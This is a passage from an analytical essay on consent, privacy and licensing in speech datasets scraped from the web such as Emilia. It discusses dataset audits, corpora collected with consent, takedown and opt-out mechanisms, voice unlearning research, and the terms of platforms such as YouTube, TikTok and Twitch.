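Podcast guests are the most likely to have understood what they were agreeing to, but they agreed only to the broadcast. A listener who phones a live show may not realise that it also goes out as video. Relatives and flatmates picked up by the microphone have agreed to nothing and may never learn that they were recorded. In Emilia, a flatmate who speaks clearly enough gets a speaker number, just as the host does.

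Dataset makers have often avoided the question of consent by choosing celebrities. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a study of image datasets, describes a common assumption that public figures give up their privacy. It also shows how loosely "celebrity" can be defined. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, began with a list of a million supposed celebrities that included private people, among them journalists and vocal privacy advocates. Makers of speech datasets have since stopped claiming that their speakers are famous.

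Research ethics normally requires a parent's permission to include a child, plus the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. Parents who post a video of their daughter can give that permission, but they agreed only to publish the video, not to the use of her voice in a dataset. Failing to ask is now harder to excuse because software can detect children's voices. Emilia2 uses a classifier to do this, and a dataset maker with such a tool could remove those clips or ask the parents for permission.

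Live streams raise a different problem, because the speaker may have counted on the words disappearing. Someone streaming to a few dozen viewers for five hours talks much as people do in company, and Twitch normally deletes stored broadcasts after a limited time. In Nissenbaum's terms, this expiry is part of the transmission principle, and a permanent clip violates it. The argument works well for a small Twitch channel whose owner saves nothing. It is weaker for YouTube, where finished streams normally stay up, and it hardly applies to commentators at a tournament with a million viewers.

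Speakers who did upload the video themselves agreed to be watched, many of them long before anyone could copy a voice from a short sample. In *A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research*, Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues (2025) cite an Australian journalist who cloned his own voice from four minutes of audio and used the copy to get into his government accounts. They ask whether scraping voices now threatens personal security much as publishing someone's credit card details does.

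The comparison overstates how much a dataset helps a thief. Someone who wants to clone a particular person's voice can take it from that person's channel more easily than from an unnamed clip. The uploader's stronger objections are that the clip helped build the cloning software and that it stays in the dataset after the video is taken down.

Asking speakers for permission to use an existing video can't make their speech less spontaneous, because it has already been recorded. Collectors can object that people talk differently when they know they are being recorded for research, but this applies only to asking before the recording. *An Ethical Highlighter* found the same concern among the makers of a face dataset, who advertised that students had been photographed from a distance without their knowledge.

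### What the audits found

Documentation is so sparse that auditors can rarely tell whether anyone asked the speakers, so they look at how the makers obtained the audio. For *Sound Check* (2025), Agnew, Barnett and colleagues went through papers on audio models posted online between May 2023 and May 2024 and listed every dataset used, stopping when further papers added few new ones. They found 175 datasets, 80 of which contained speech. Makers had scraped 24 per cent of the speech datasets from websites, compared with 36 per cent of the music datasets. YouTube was the most common source, and 25 of the 175 datasets drew on it.

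A quarter is a modest share, but it would have looked larger if the auditors had counted hours. The 80 speech datasets total 573,522 hours, but 400,000 of those are recordings of the European Parliament and 100,000 are podcasts that Spotify released and later withdrew. That leaves about 73,500 hours. Emilia-Large, which came out after the audit's window closed, has nearly three times as many.

The team then examined nine widely used datasets more closely, and members listened to samples. One was AudioSet, Google's collection of two million ten-second YouTube clips, released in 2017 as links. Many of the clips were more than ten years old and had fewer than a thousand views, so almost nobody would have come across them. Agnew and colleagues call this obscurity "practical privacy" and argue that inclusion in the dataset destroys it. Some clips showed children talking to the camera, but the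 paper gives no count. Datasets drawn from YouTube often came with metadata that let users work out speakers' names.

Agnew and colleagues recommend that dataset makers seek active, informed consent, or at least use only audio whose licence allows remixing and commercial use. The licence condition protects whoever owns the recording but does little for anyone else in it.

To study the shift away from asking speakers first, Leschanowsky and colleagues recorded which datasets were used in 673 papers on speaker recognition from Interspeech, a leading speech conference, between 2012 and 2021. In the early years, researchers relied on Switchboard and Mixer, two series of telephone call datasets. The Linguistic Data Consortium recruited and paid the callers, obtained ethics approval, and kept names apart from the recordings. By 2020 and 2021, more than half of all evaluations used the first release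 of VoxCeleb, a later dataset whose makers did not ask speakers for consent.

VoxCeleb probably became popular partly because it was free to download, while a subscription to the consortium costs a university $3,850 and a company $27,500. Corpora made with consent had to compete with a dataset whose makers had not paid the speakers.

The study also criticises the older corpora, however. Mixer's records can include a caller's occupation, ethnicity, height, weight and smoking habits, and other researchers later used them to train software that identifies smokers. Callers talked about politics, religion and, in some interviews, their family history, and to the auditors' knowledge nobody cut personal details out of the audio. VoxCeleb has much less metadata, with gender for every speaker and nationality for the first release. The callers' consent reflected what people knew at the time, and Leschanowsky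 and colleagues doubt that they would agree again if they understood voice cloning.

ASVspoof, the fourth family in the study, shows how speakers' consent can fail to cover new uses of their recordings, even within a few years. Its makers use existing recordings to produce fake speech so that others can test ways of detecting it. Some of the recordings came from VCTK, a speech corpus whose speakers had read newspaper sentences aloud. Those speakers may never have imagined that their voices would be used to make fake speech, even for a good purpose.

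More than 80 per cent of Mixer's speakers have no entry for smoking, and 99 per cent have none for education or family. Some of those gaps may be clerical, but callers could also decline to answer. Speakers in a scraped dataset cannot decline, because a classifier labels all of them.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reviewed 220 speech datasets and found that the documentation left many ethical questions unanswered. When they tried their own documentation form on five popular datasets, only CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, came with a description of what had been removed to protect people. Fewer than a tenth of the datasets they reviewed were balanced by age and gender.

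### Corpora built another way

Even if asking speakers first is right, it also has to be feasible. Common Voice, whose volunteers read sentences aloud, is the largest test of whether it is. The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, which presents the work of Common Voice's parent, Mozilla, lists 36,000 hours from more than a million contributors in 300 languages. Recruiting that many people is impressive, but the average is only about two minutes per contributor and 120 hours per language. Agnew and colleagues found the sound noticeably worse than in studio collections, with frequent background noise and the click of the key that ended the recording.

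Even Common Voice meets only part of the standard. Mozilla releases it under CC0, a public dedication that gives up all control, so contributors consent to every future use at once and cannot recall copies that others have made. Mozilla has since opened a second platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, where groups that want narrower terms can choose a licence, decide who gets access and charge a fee. This partly addresses complaints like those of Māori speakers, who, Agnew and colleagues report, have accused OpenAI of training Whisper on recordings of their language without permission. Because a language belongs to a community, one speaker's consent may not be enough. But the platform gives these controls to whoever supplies the dataset, and a researcher who uploads old interviews may have no more connection to the speakers than a YouTube uploader does.

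Paying people gives better speech and better labels, but at a smaller scale. For Casual Conversations, Meta paid about 3,000 people to talk on camera, and they stated their own age and gender. The dataset is meant for testing whether software works equally well for different groups, and a few thousand people are plenty for that.

Paying speakers would cost much more for training data. Switchboard paid a dollar a minute in 2005. At that rate, 100,000 hours, the amount at which gains levelled off in Emilia's experiments, would cost $6 million, not counting recruitment, checking or two decades of inflation. Few university laboratories could afford that, but a large AI company could. This weakens the claim that consent at scale is impossible for anyone but academics.

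Parliamentary recordings differ from scraped video because members speak for the record. VoxPopuli contains 400,000 hours of European Parliament recordings, nearly twice as much as Emilia-Large, although only a small fraction have transcripts. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) matched recordings of the Israeli parliament to official records and obtained 2,307 hours from 393 legislators, with verified birth years and genders. Some legislators appear over a span of 15 years, so researchers can use the corpus to study how a voice ages, which they can't do reliably with scraped collections that rely on guessed ages.

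Legislators did not consent to every use of their recordings either. Marmor and colleagues also tested whether software could infer speakers' religion from their voices. Overall, it did no better than always guessing the most common religion, but it identified 75 per cent of the Muslim speakers, perhaps because many have Arabic as a first language. Members of parliament expect the public to judge their arguments, but using software to sort them by faith is a different use of the recordings, and the paper does not discuss consent. Parliamentary speech is also limited as training data because debate is a single register, and the speakers in VoxKnesset skew old.

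MSP-Podcast, a standard emotion recognition dataset from the University of Texas at Dallas, falls between scraping recordings and asking speakers for permission. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) calls it the largest speech emotion dataset today and describes the podcasts as freely available, while *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) states that the makers obtained them under commercial licences. An open licence that allows commercial use would fit both descriptions. Either way, permission comes from the podcast's owner, and nobody asks the speakers individually.

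The dataset is small compared with Emilia. Version 1.11 has 237 hours from more than 1,500 speakers, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), and version 1.12 has 324 hours, according to *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025). At least five people rate every clip, choosing an emotion from a list and scoring how positive, excited and dominant the speaker sounds on a seven-point scale. *EMO-SUPERB* reports 14,363 raters. Another way to get full consent is to hire actors, as RAVDESS did with 24 professionals, but acted anger may not sound much like real anger. Natural emotion is the hardest kind of speech to collect by asking first, since people rarely lose their temper during a scheduled recording.

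| Corpus | Size | Basis for use | Kind of speech | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 36,000 hours | Volunteers donate recordings | Sentences read aloud | Speakers, if they choose |
| Mixer | 5,000–20,000 calls per dataset | Paid participants, ethics review | Phone calls and interviews | Speakers |
| Casual Conversations | About 3,000 people | Paid participants | Unscripted talk on camera | Speakers |
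| VoxKnesset | 2,307 hours | Official public record | Parliamentary debate | Official records |
| MSP-Podcast | 324 hours | Licence from podcast owners | Podcast talk | Five or more raters per clip |

These corpora can replace scraped speech for most testing, and for any study that requires speakers' true age or gender. Common Voice is often the best material for speech recognition in small languages. None of them provides the hundred thousand hours of varied, lively speech in one language that Emilia was meant to provide for training speech synthesis.

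Asking after the fact might work. The Common Pile's hand-picked YouTube channels number a little over 2,000, and writing to that many owners is tedious but feasible, whereas writing to the uploaders of four million videos is not. Those channels could yield roughly 180,000 hours of clean clips. If one owner in four agreed, and the channels were of similar size, a dataset maker would have about 45,000 hours, close to the point where Emilia's gains began to slow. Owners who keep in touch with their guests could pass the question on, at least for interviews and podcasts. Nobody could trace every voice in the background, but a dataset maker could discard the voice of anyone who had not answered, and the software that separates speakers already does most of the processing this requires.

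## The case for use without consent under safeguards

A dataset maker could write to two thousand channel owners, but not to everyone whose voice is in Emilia, because nobody has a list of them. Supporters of a middle position accept that speakers have an interest in what happens to their recordings. They hold that a dataset maker who cannot ask millions of people may still go ahead, provided that the release limits the harm and people who object can have their recordings removed. Ethics boards reason similarly about old medical records, where they may waive consent if the risk to patients is small and asking them all is impracticable. The argument therefore depends on safeguards that keep the risk to speakers small.

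Dataset makers adopt this position more often than they defend it. *YTCommentVerse* (2025), a collection of YouTube comments, says in a sentence that contacting millions of users "would be impractical", and assumes that people know a public comment is visible to anyone. More care went into *BiliPicks* (2026), which covers seven years of weekly picks on Bilibili and viewers' comments on them. The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the project without individual consent. The dataset omits viewers' account identifiers, gives posting dates without times, and withholds the text of 2.4 million flagged messages, about 1.4 per cent of the total. Its terms forbid users to re-identify, contact or profile anyone, and it provides a contact for corrections and removals. The paper concedes that searchable quotations and images can still identify people, and the dataset keeps the uploaders'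 names.

Some people who study dataset governance want an outside body to look after datasets. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* discusses a proposal for independent organisations that would do this for as long as a dataset exists, and warns that they would be hard to fund. Researchers who audit web-scraped datasets tend to be less satisfied with safeguards, and some want dataset makers to ask for consent first.

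### Links instead of audio

A URL-only release is meant to leave control with the uploader, because a deleted video drops out for anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The best measurements of how this works come from images. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 for research on image models, lists 12.8 billion captioned image links. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download a random 12.8 million of the images in April 2025. They found that 21.4 per cent of the links failed, though all had worked two years earlier. Of the failures, 35.4 per cent were dead links and another 19 per cent were refused by the server. Some of the refused images still opened in an ordinary browser, so their sites were probably blocking the download program.

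About a fifth of the images had therefore become unavailable to new users without anyone having to file a request. But the captions stayed in the published table, and earlier users kept their copies of the images. The same would happen with Emilia2, where an estimate of a speaker's age could remain after the video it came from is gone, unless the makers remove it from the files.

The loss of videos over time also hampers research, because teams that download a dataset in different years train on different data. Dataset curators interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) worried that items would disappear and leave their collections unbalanced. Careful researchers therefore have a good reason to keep private copies, which remain after an uploader deletes the original video.

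Publishing links instead of files also moves responsibility from the curator to the user. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a curator who publishes only links hosts nothing that could infringe copyright, while each user who runs the download script must comply with the terms of every site it visits. Users may not realise this and may assume that the curator has already dealt with consent. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of five billion image links, and asked for their removal. One of its makers answered that the hosting website was responsible, since LAION did not host the images.

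The terms attached to speech from YouTube are easier to check than those attached to many images in CommonPool. About 46 per cent of the English samples from CommonPool's fifty most common web domains pointed to storage or hosting services. A user following such a link finds the picture but not the page it appeared on, and so cannot check that page's terms. A YouTube address leads to the video's own page, which shows the channel and the licence, so the maker of a speech dataset could recheck every source before each new version.

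### What Emilia's terms protect

Gated access is meant to keep out people who will not accept conditions and to record who has the data. He and colleagues set six conditions on Emilia's page. Three cover the licences, a disclaimer of any warranty and an indemnity. The others let users share the data with colleagues who accept the same terms, require a company employee to have authority to bind the company, and allow He and colleagues to end anyone's access at any time.

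These terms mostly protect the authors. The user agrees to indemnify them, along with their employees, trustees, officers and agents, against claims over any copies the user makes of copyrighted material. If an uploader sued over such a copy, the user would have promised to cover the cost, though a doctoral student could hardly afford it. The indemnity does not directly benefit speakers. It might make users more careful, but only those who read the terms and expect someone to sue.

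The conditions do not forbid users to identify speakers, clone a particular person's voice or infer new facts about anyone, whereas the BiliPicks terms partly forbid these uses. The conditions also do not require users who lose access to delete their copies. Emilia-Large takes up 4.5 terabytes, and closing a Hugging Face account does not delete files the user has already downloaded.

Registration could still be useful. The curators interviewed in 2024 complained that they could not find out who used their datasets, and one said that even citations were a poor guide. Registration gives He and colleagues contact details for users, so if a speaker asked for removal, they could send those users a list of clips to delete. The terms do not commit them to do this or users to comply, and colleagues who received the data second-hand would not be among the registered contacts. Adding both commitments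 to the terms would take almost no effort.

### Copies, models and imitations

Emilia's conditions of use carry over unevenly to copies derived from it. *Emilia EN Pocket Mimi continuous latents*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains nearly all of the original Emilia's English speech in compressed form, about 46,600 hours in 18 million clips. A neural network converted each second of audio from 24,000 samples to 400 numbers. Researchers can train a speech model on these numbers without processing the audio again, and a matching decoder can turn them back into sound.

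The page for this copy warns that the numbers can retain enough information to rebuild recognisable speech and should not be treated as anonymised. The owner reviews each access request by hand, bans redistribution, and requires users to honour takedown requests about the source material. These conditions are stricter than Emilia's own. But users can honour a takedown request only if it reaches them, and a speaker who objects would have to discover this copy separately or rely on someone to pass the request along.

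Emilia's non-commercial licence has had some effect, thanks to an outsider. k2-fsa, a group that publishes open-source speech software, released a speech model trained on Emilia under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. In *How this can be Apache-2.0 if it used Emilia as dataset*, the Hugging Face user vquilonr asked how that was possible. In response, the group changed the model's licence to a non-commercial one. Anyone who had already downloaded the model had received it under the Apache licence.

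Emilia's licence at least matches what its makers want. CommonPool's curators wrote that they did not condone using it for deployed models, but they released the table under CC BY, which permits commercial use. LAION-5B's makers advised against deployment without careful checks, and companies trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of it.

Much of Emilia's use needs no enforcement because the terms allow it. A company that sells AI voice models lists Emilia-YODAS among its training sources, alongside recordings whose providers it says it paid fairly. The licence for that half of Emilia permits this, and the company credits Amphion, as Emilia's publisher, but not the people in the videos. In research, *BareWave* (2026) describes a voice-cloning system, the kind of model that worries speakers, trained on 19,400 hours of Emilia's English speech.

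Emilia's method has spread along with its data. Mesolitica's *Malaysian Emilia* applies it to about 116,000 hours of Malaysian and Singaporean YouTube material, including cartoons, podcasts, old films, parliamentary debates and dialect speech, and has so far produced roughly 15,000 hours of clips. Instead of Emilia's conditions, the Malaysian dataset's page has a statement that the videos belong to their owners and a paragraph on fair use under American copyright law. No rule about Emilia's own files could have prevented this, because the technique is public.

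### Cleaning, takedown and opt-out signals

CommonPool's curators also tried to remove personal information before release. They ran a face detector over the images and supplied the position of each detected face, so that the download script blurs those faces by default. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million faces. They also found images of passports, credit cards and driving licences. They estimate that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 images of résumés whose owners they could match to an online profile. Some résumés listed disabilities or children's birth dates.

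Those numbers do not apply to speech, where the equivalent of a passport image is a spoken detail such as a full name, an address or a diagnosis. Transcripts make these details searchable, and Emilia's filters do not screen for them. As with the detector, even a low error rate in an automatic filter will produce a great many mistakes at this scale. Even a filter that worked perfectly could be misused. CommonPool users can switch the blurring off and use the face positions to find the faces. Similarly, users could use a tag for children's voices to collect those clips instead of discarding them.

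Blurring also had little effect on the performance of image models. Voice anonymisation, which replaces a speaker's voice with another, would harm speech synthesis more, because it would remove much of what the model is supposed to learn.

Opt-out signals apply earlier, when data is collected. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated programs it wants to keep out. Lee and colleagues looked at CommonPool's fifty most common web domains, which supply about 45 per cent of its English samples. Among samples from sites whose file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's collection program, 93 per cent came from sites that banned it completely. CommonPool's download tool does not identify itself as any of the banned programs, so it collects many of the same images. Common Crawl, the archive from which the curators took their links, obeys these files. Many sites now ban its program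 too, but Lee and colleagues suspect that they did so only after the archive had copied their pages.

YouTube controls its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Uploaders cannot edit it, and other people who appear in their videos have even less say. Even full compliance with the file therefore does not show whether the people recorded wanted their speech used.

The remaining safeguard is removal on request. Hugging Face has offered a tool from the company Spawning AI that lets people search datasets for their material and ask for its removal. Hong and colleagues do not regard this as meaningful consent, since people must first learn that they are in a dataset and then request removal themselves. LAION-5B's makers had built a search page partly to help people find pictures of themselves, but strangers could use it too. A similar service for voices would take a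 recording and return matching clips, so anyone with a recording of a speaker could use it to re-identify them. Emilia's page describes no removal procedure for uploaders who find their videos in its address list.

When makers withdraw a whole dataset, old versions survive. LAION took down LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, the major image models had already been trained on the old version. The face datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC also remained online in altered forms after they were withdrawn. In some versions, people had added masks to the faces to improve face recognition during the pandemic. According to the 2022 ethics report, derived versions can also lose the original warnings.

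### Documentation

Users can learn from documentation what a dataset contains, how its makers obtained it and how it should not be used. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, using 143 questions in groups such as consent, privacy and maintenance. The scoring was generous, since a dataset passed on consent if its documents gave a positive answer to any one of nine questions. Even so, consent and privacy were almost entirely missing from the documentation of scraped datasets and of datasets derived from others. Very few of the 114 had a process for removing a record, numbering versions or retiring the dataset.

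The last of these findings matters most for the middle view. If a dataset's maker deletes a clip without publishing a new numbered version, the deletion affects only future downloads, because people who already have a copy cannot tell that it is out of date.

Other gaps may be failures of reporting. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) audited eight speech corpora and found that only three disclosed an ethics review, but noted that companies may review projects without announcing it. Two of the eight, Fairspeech and CCV2, may be used to test models but not to train them. If users respect that restriction, it keeps the voices out of synthesis software. It would suit a scraped test set, but not Emilia, which is meant for training.

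Warnings alone seem to change little. CommonPool's documentation included a warning that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present, but Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets.

### Withdrawing a voice after training

Even if Emilia's makers and every user of the dataset deleted a woman's clips, models trained on her voice would still exist. She might want those models to lose whatever they retain of her recordings, and also to lose the ability to speak in her voice. Machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model, has produced very different results for these two aims.

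Speech recognition is the more hopeful case. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 100 speakers from VCTK and then tried to make it unlearn five of them. They tested this with a simple classifier that guessed from the model's internal signals whether a speaker had been in the training data. Such guesses are a privacy risk if, say, all the speakers were patients. On new recordings of the five, the classifier scored 60.1 per cent against the original model and 52.6 per cent after unlearning. It scored 52.7 per cent against a model trained without them, which is close to chance. The recogniser still worked for the five, whose word error rate rose from 8.90 to 9.55 per cent. A cruder method, which reverses the training on their data, raised their error rate to 99.6 per cent. With that method, people who withdrew their recordings would no longer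 be able to use the software.

*Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports encouraging results for emotion classifiers with an unlearning method that does not need the rest of the training data. That would help a later user who no longer has the data. The test was small and used clean studio speech from known speakers.

Deleting a speaker's recordings from the training data hardly protects them from voice cloning. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained VoiceBox on 50,000 hours of audiobooks, then trained it again from scratch without ten of the readers. Given a sample of one of those readers' voices, the second model copied it almost as well as the first. Modern cloning systems learn how voices vary in general, so they can still imitate a speaker who has withdrawn.

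The team's remedy was to train the model not to imitate the ten speakers. Given only a text, the original VoiceBox speaks in a random voice. The researchers used this output as the training target whenever the voice prompt came from one of the ten, and kept training the model normally on everyone else. Listeners rated the similarity to the real speaker from 1 to 5, giving the original model 4.44 and the altered one 1.28.

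Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, tested withdrawal on Emilia itself. They took F5-TTS, a cloning model trained on Emilia, and treated ten of its English speakers as having opted out. Further training on Emilia without those ten made no difference. Their own method, TruS, requires no training and acts while the model is generating speech. At selected points inside the model, it compares the signal for the opted-out speaker with an average over 30 other people and obtains a direction *S*, of length 1, that marks what is distinctive about the voice. It then subtracts that part from the signal *X*:

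*X*′ = *X* − α (*X* · *S*) *S*

The researchers set the strength α to 1.2. The table gives the similarity between the generated and real voices, as measured by software. Each team took its own measurements, so the figures are comparable only within a system.

| System | Version | Withdrawn speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox (audiobooks) | Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| VoiceBox | Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
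| VoiceBox | Taught to use random voices | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| F5-TTS (Emilia) | Original | 0.657 | 0.678 |
| F5-TTS | Trained further without the ten | 0.656 | 0.654 |
| F5-TTS | Taught to use random voices | 0.510 | 0.549 |
| F5-TTS | TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 |

Kim and colleagues found that their method reduced similarity to the level of two unrelated people. When Lee, Shin and Lee applied it to F5-TTS, with 430 hours of training on two graphics cards, it worked much less well and also damaged the model's copies of everyone else. They were testing a rival's method, so their result calls for some caution, but the method evidently does not transfer easily. TruS leaves other speakers alone because it switches on only for people who have opted out. It also reduced similarity for speakers who were never in Emilia, from 0.668 to 0.488, which is still a partial likeness.

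Emilia's speaker labels do not carry over from one recording to the next, so removing someone who appears in several videos would mean comparing their voice with every clip in the collection.

These experiments also involve very few people. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, effectively suppressed up to 15 speakers in another cloning model, StyleTTS2. With 100 speakers, some output still resembled a blocked speaker too closely. They also tested a filter that compares each incoming voice sample with those of the blocked speakers and rejects matches. With 15 blocked speakers who had not been in the training data, the filter reduced the similarity score for those speakers from 0.90 to 0.64, but it also reduced the score for everyone else from 0.89 to 0.68 because it rejected people who merely sounded similar.

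Kim and colleagues foresaw that protecting one person's voice may deny the cloning service to people with similar voices. Methods that work from a list of protected people also need a voice sample or embedding of each person on it. To stay out of a cloning system, people would therefore have to give its operator the voice data they wanted to keep from it.

Operators of speech recognition systems can use a similar list to leave people out of transcripts. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a method that cut the leakage of opted-out speakers' rarer words by 25.4 per cent on one set of meeting recordings and 42.7 per cent on another. Some of their words still appeared in the transcripts, even in passages where nobody else was speaking.

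Safeguards that act during use work only if somebody runs them. A company that offers cloning through its own website can run them and add a name to the list the same day. But F5-TTS is a free download, so a person who wants to imitate somebody on the list can run it without the extra code.

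## What platform terms and open licences permit

Uploading a video to YouTube gives other users only a limited right to reuse it, although some defenders of in-the-wild datasets assume that people who post in public have already agreed to reuse. YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) leave ownership with the uploader, who grants YouTube broad rights to use the video in its own business and that of its sister companies. Other users may copy, distribute and adapt the video only through features of the site, such as the player or an embedded copy on another page. A laboratory that downloads the file and cuts it into clips is using it independently of YouTube, which the terms do not allow. Unless the uploader chose a more open licence, the laboratory does not have the uploader's permission.

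An uploader cannot give permission on his grandmother's behalf, even if she has her own YouTube account, because users license only what they themselves provide.

TikTok has had separate US terms since 23 January 2026, when a new joint venture became the operator there (Duong and Naidu, *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, 2026). Under TikTok's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 15 July, uploaders let the company use their videos to train machine learning models for itself and its business partners. Depending on their settings, they also give other users a perpetual licence to download and adapt the videos, but only in accordance with the terms, which ban scraping.

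TikTok requires uploaders to promise that they have every consent needed to post a video and distribute it on the platform. It also bars them from posting anything that breaks laws requiring the consent of people whose images appear in it, though this clause does not mention voices. Someone who films a friend at a party and posts the video therefore promises TikTok that she has given any consent needed. That promise does not mean she consented, and it concerns posting on TikTok rather than inclusion in a dataset.

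### Rules against collecting

YouTube bans downloading unless the service itself allows it or YouTube and, if applicable, the rights holders give written permission. It also bans automated access without its written permission, except by public search engines that follow its robots.txt file. Neither ban has an exception for research. The VoxLingua107 paper interprets the download ban as targeting only people seeking profit, but this is hard to reconcile with the current wording, which permits "personal, non-commercial use" only for viewing and listening.

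A separate YouTube rule forbids users to "collect or harvest any information that might identify a person", with usernames and faces as examples. In 2020, YouTube said it was clarifying its restrictions on collecting facial-recognition data. Voices are not among the examples, but the terms describe all examples as illustrative, so the rule could well cover speaker embeddings. The person in the video, and not just the uploader, has a say here, since collection is allowed if "that person" permits it. However, YouTube can also allow it without asking them.

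YouTube similarly forbids developers who use its official programming interface from harvesting, inferring or storing identifying information. A team that downloads audio with free software never signs up for that interface, so only the general terms could apply to it.

In April 2026, YouTube made only cosmetic edits to the terms of service that took effect in December 2023, according to *YouTube Terms of Service* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies.

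Twitch prohibits data mining, robots and similar ways of gathering data, and all downloading except page caching, according to the clauses in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on data mining and scraping* (2026). Downloading matches from Twitch, as the Game-MUG team did, would break the current rules. Twitch also bans interfering with its security features and treats use of the site as acceptance of its terms.

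TikTok's American terms forbid extracting data by automated means "for any purpose" without written approval. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), which used automated accounts to study the app's recommendations, argued that its academic audit complied with TikTok's terms because they then banned scraping only for commercial purposes.

Bilibili's position depends more on Chinese law. An older version of its user agreement, quoted by reikousami, a volunteer who annotates terms of service, requires users to obey a list of Chinese statutes, including the copyright law. The law firm Han Kun (2026) also cites Article 13 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, which forbids obtaining or using another party's lawfully held data by improper means, such as getting round technical protections. Han Kun adds that large-scale scraping of public data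 may count as unfair competition if it substantially replaces the platform's service or free-rides on its data. In either case the claim belongs to the platform. A free set of ten-second clips hardly replaces Bilibili, so how a team got past the site's protections would probably matter more in court.

### Who can enforce the terms

Terms of service are a contract, so normally only the parties can sue over a breach. If a dataset maker breaks YouTube's terms, YouTube can close the maker's accounts or sue. Neither the uploader nor the speaker is a party to that contract, and a court would probably not let them enforce it.

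YouTube itself might struggle to enforce its terms in court. It would have to show that the dataset maker had agreed to them, which is harder if nobody logged in. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, because Meta's terms did not cover scraping public pages while logged out. Another judge in the same court dismissed a complaint by X, formerly Twitter, against the same company. He reasoned that X was trying to control the copying of its users' posts, which copyright law leaves to the users who own them. YouTube is in a similar position, since its uploaders keep ownership of their videos. However, YouTube's terms are worded differently from Meta's, and neither decision binds other courts.

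YouTube's terms also require any claim to begin within a year of the breach. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) presented its YouTube collection in June 2024, so a contract claim over those downloads has probably expired. Under the same terms, YouTube does not waive its rights by failing to act at once, so its silence before the deadline did not amount to permission.

A later user who downloads Emilia from Hugging Face has not used YouTube, and so has not broken its terms. That user's contract is with He and colleagues. With a URL-only release, however, every user who downloads the audio breaks YouTube's download ban. *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024), a survey, explains that researchers share links because YouTube's terms prevent them from sharing audio files. But the dataset maker has usually already downloaded the audio to compute the labels.

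Some teams have avoided YouTube because of its ban on downloading. *The People's Speech* (2021), an English speech recognition dataset meant for commercial use, looked for openly licensed recordings on Vimeo and the Internet Archive instead. The team's lawyers had advised that downloading from YouTube might not be acceptable even when the uploader had chosen a Creative Commons licence. Most later teams have taken the risk, and so far the ban seems to have hindered the teams that followed it more than those that ignored it.

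The terms are most effective at shifting costs among the people who agreed to them. Downloaders bound by YouTube's terms must compensate the company for claims that arise because they violated someone's privacy. An uploader must do the same if his video harms a third party. Users of Emilia promise to indemnify He and colleagues. If the grandmother sued YouTube, her grandson might owe YouTube its legal costs, but none of these parties has promised her anything.

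### YouTube's third-party training setting

In December 2024 YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI models on their videos. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, the setting is off by default. Creators who turn it on can choose companies from a list or allow all companies, including unlisted ones. YouTube may then share their videos with those companies, but it does not arrange payment and warns that it cannot control what a company does.

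Tubefilter's *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024) lists 18 companies in the first version of the setting. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* has 17, including OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Anthropic. Google is not listed because the setting covers only third parties. An uploader who leaves it off has still given YouTube the broad licence described above, which is arguably wide enough to cover training by Google.

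YouTube shares a video for third-party training only if everyone with rights in it agrees. According to YouTube's *Allow third-party training*, this includes companies that claim the video through Content ID, the system that finds copyrighted material in uploads. If a man uploads a video in which only his grandmother speaks and a song plays in the background, the record label could block the video's use for training, but his grandmother could not.

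Anyone can look up a video's status by its identifier through a YouTube service, without logging in. Dataset makers already collect these identifiers, so they could check every video before a release. Creators can change the setting at any time, but the change can take up to seven days to appear and doesn't remove files that companies already have.

YouTube's training setting can contradict a video's licence. YODAS v3 contains only videos with a Creative Commons licence, but many of their uploaders have presumably never touched the training setting, so a lookup would show that training is not allowed. The licence is then better evidence of what the uploader wanted, because the uploader had to choose it and YouTube chose the default setting. An uploader who allowed only a few companies to train on a video has expressed a real preference, and a careful dataset maker would respect it even though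 the licence does not require that.

### A podcast under CC BY

Suppose a podcast host interviews a retired nurse about her career, posts the video on YouTube and selects the Creative Commons option. Anyone who gives credit may then reuse the host's work, even for profit, although the nurse did not choose a licence.

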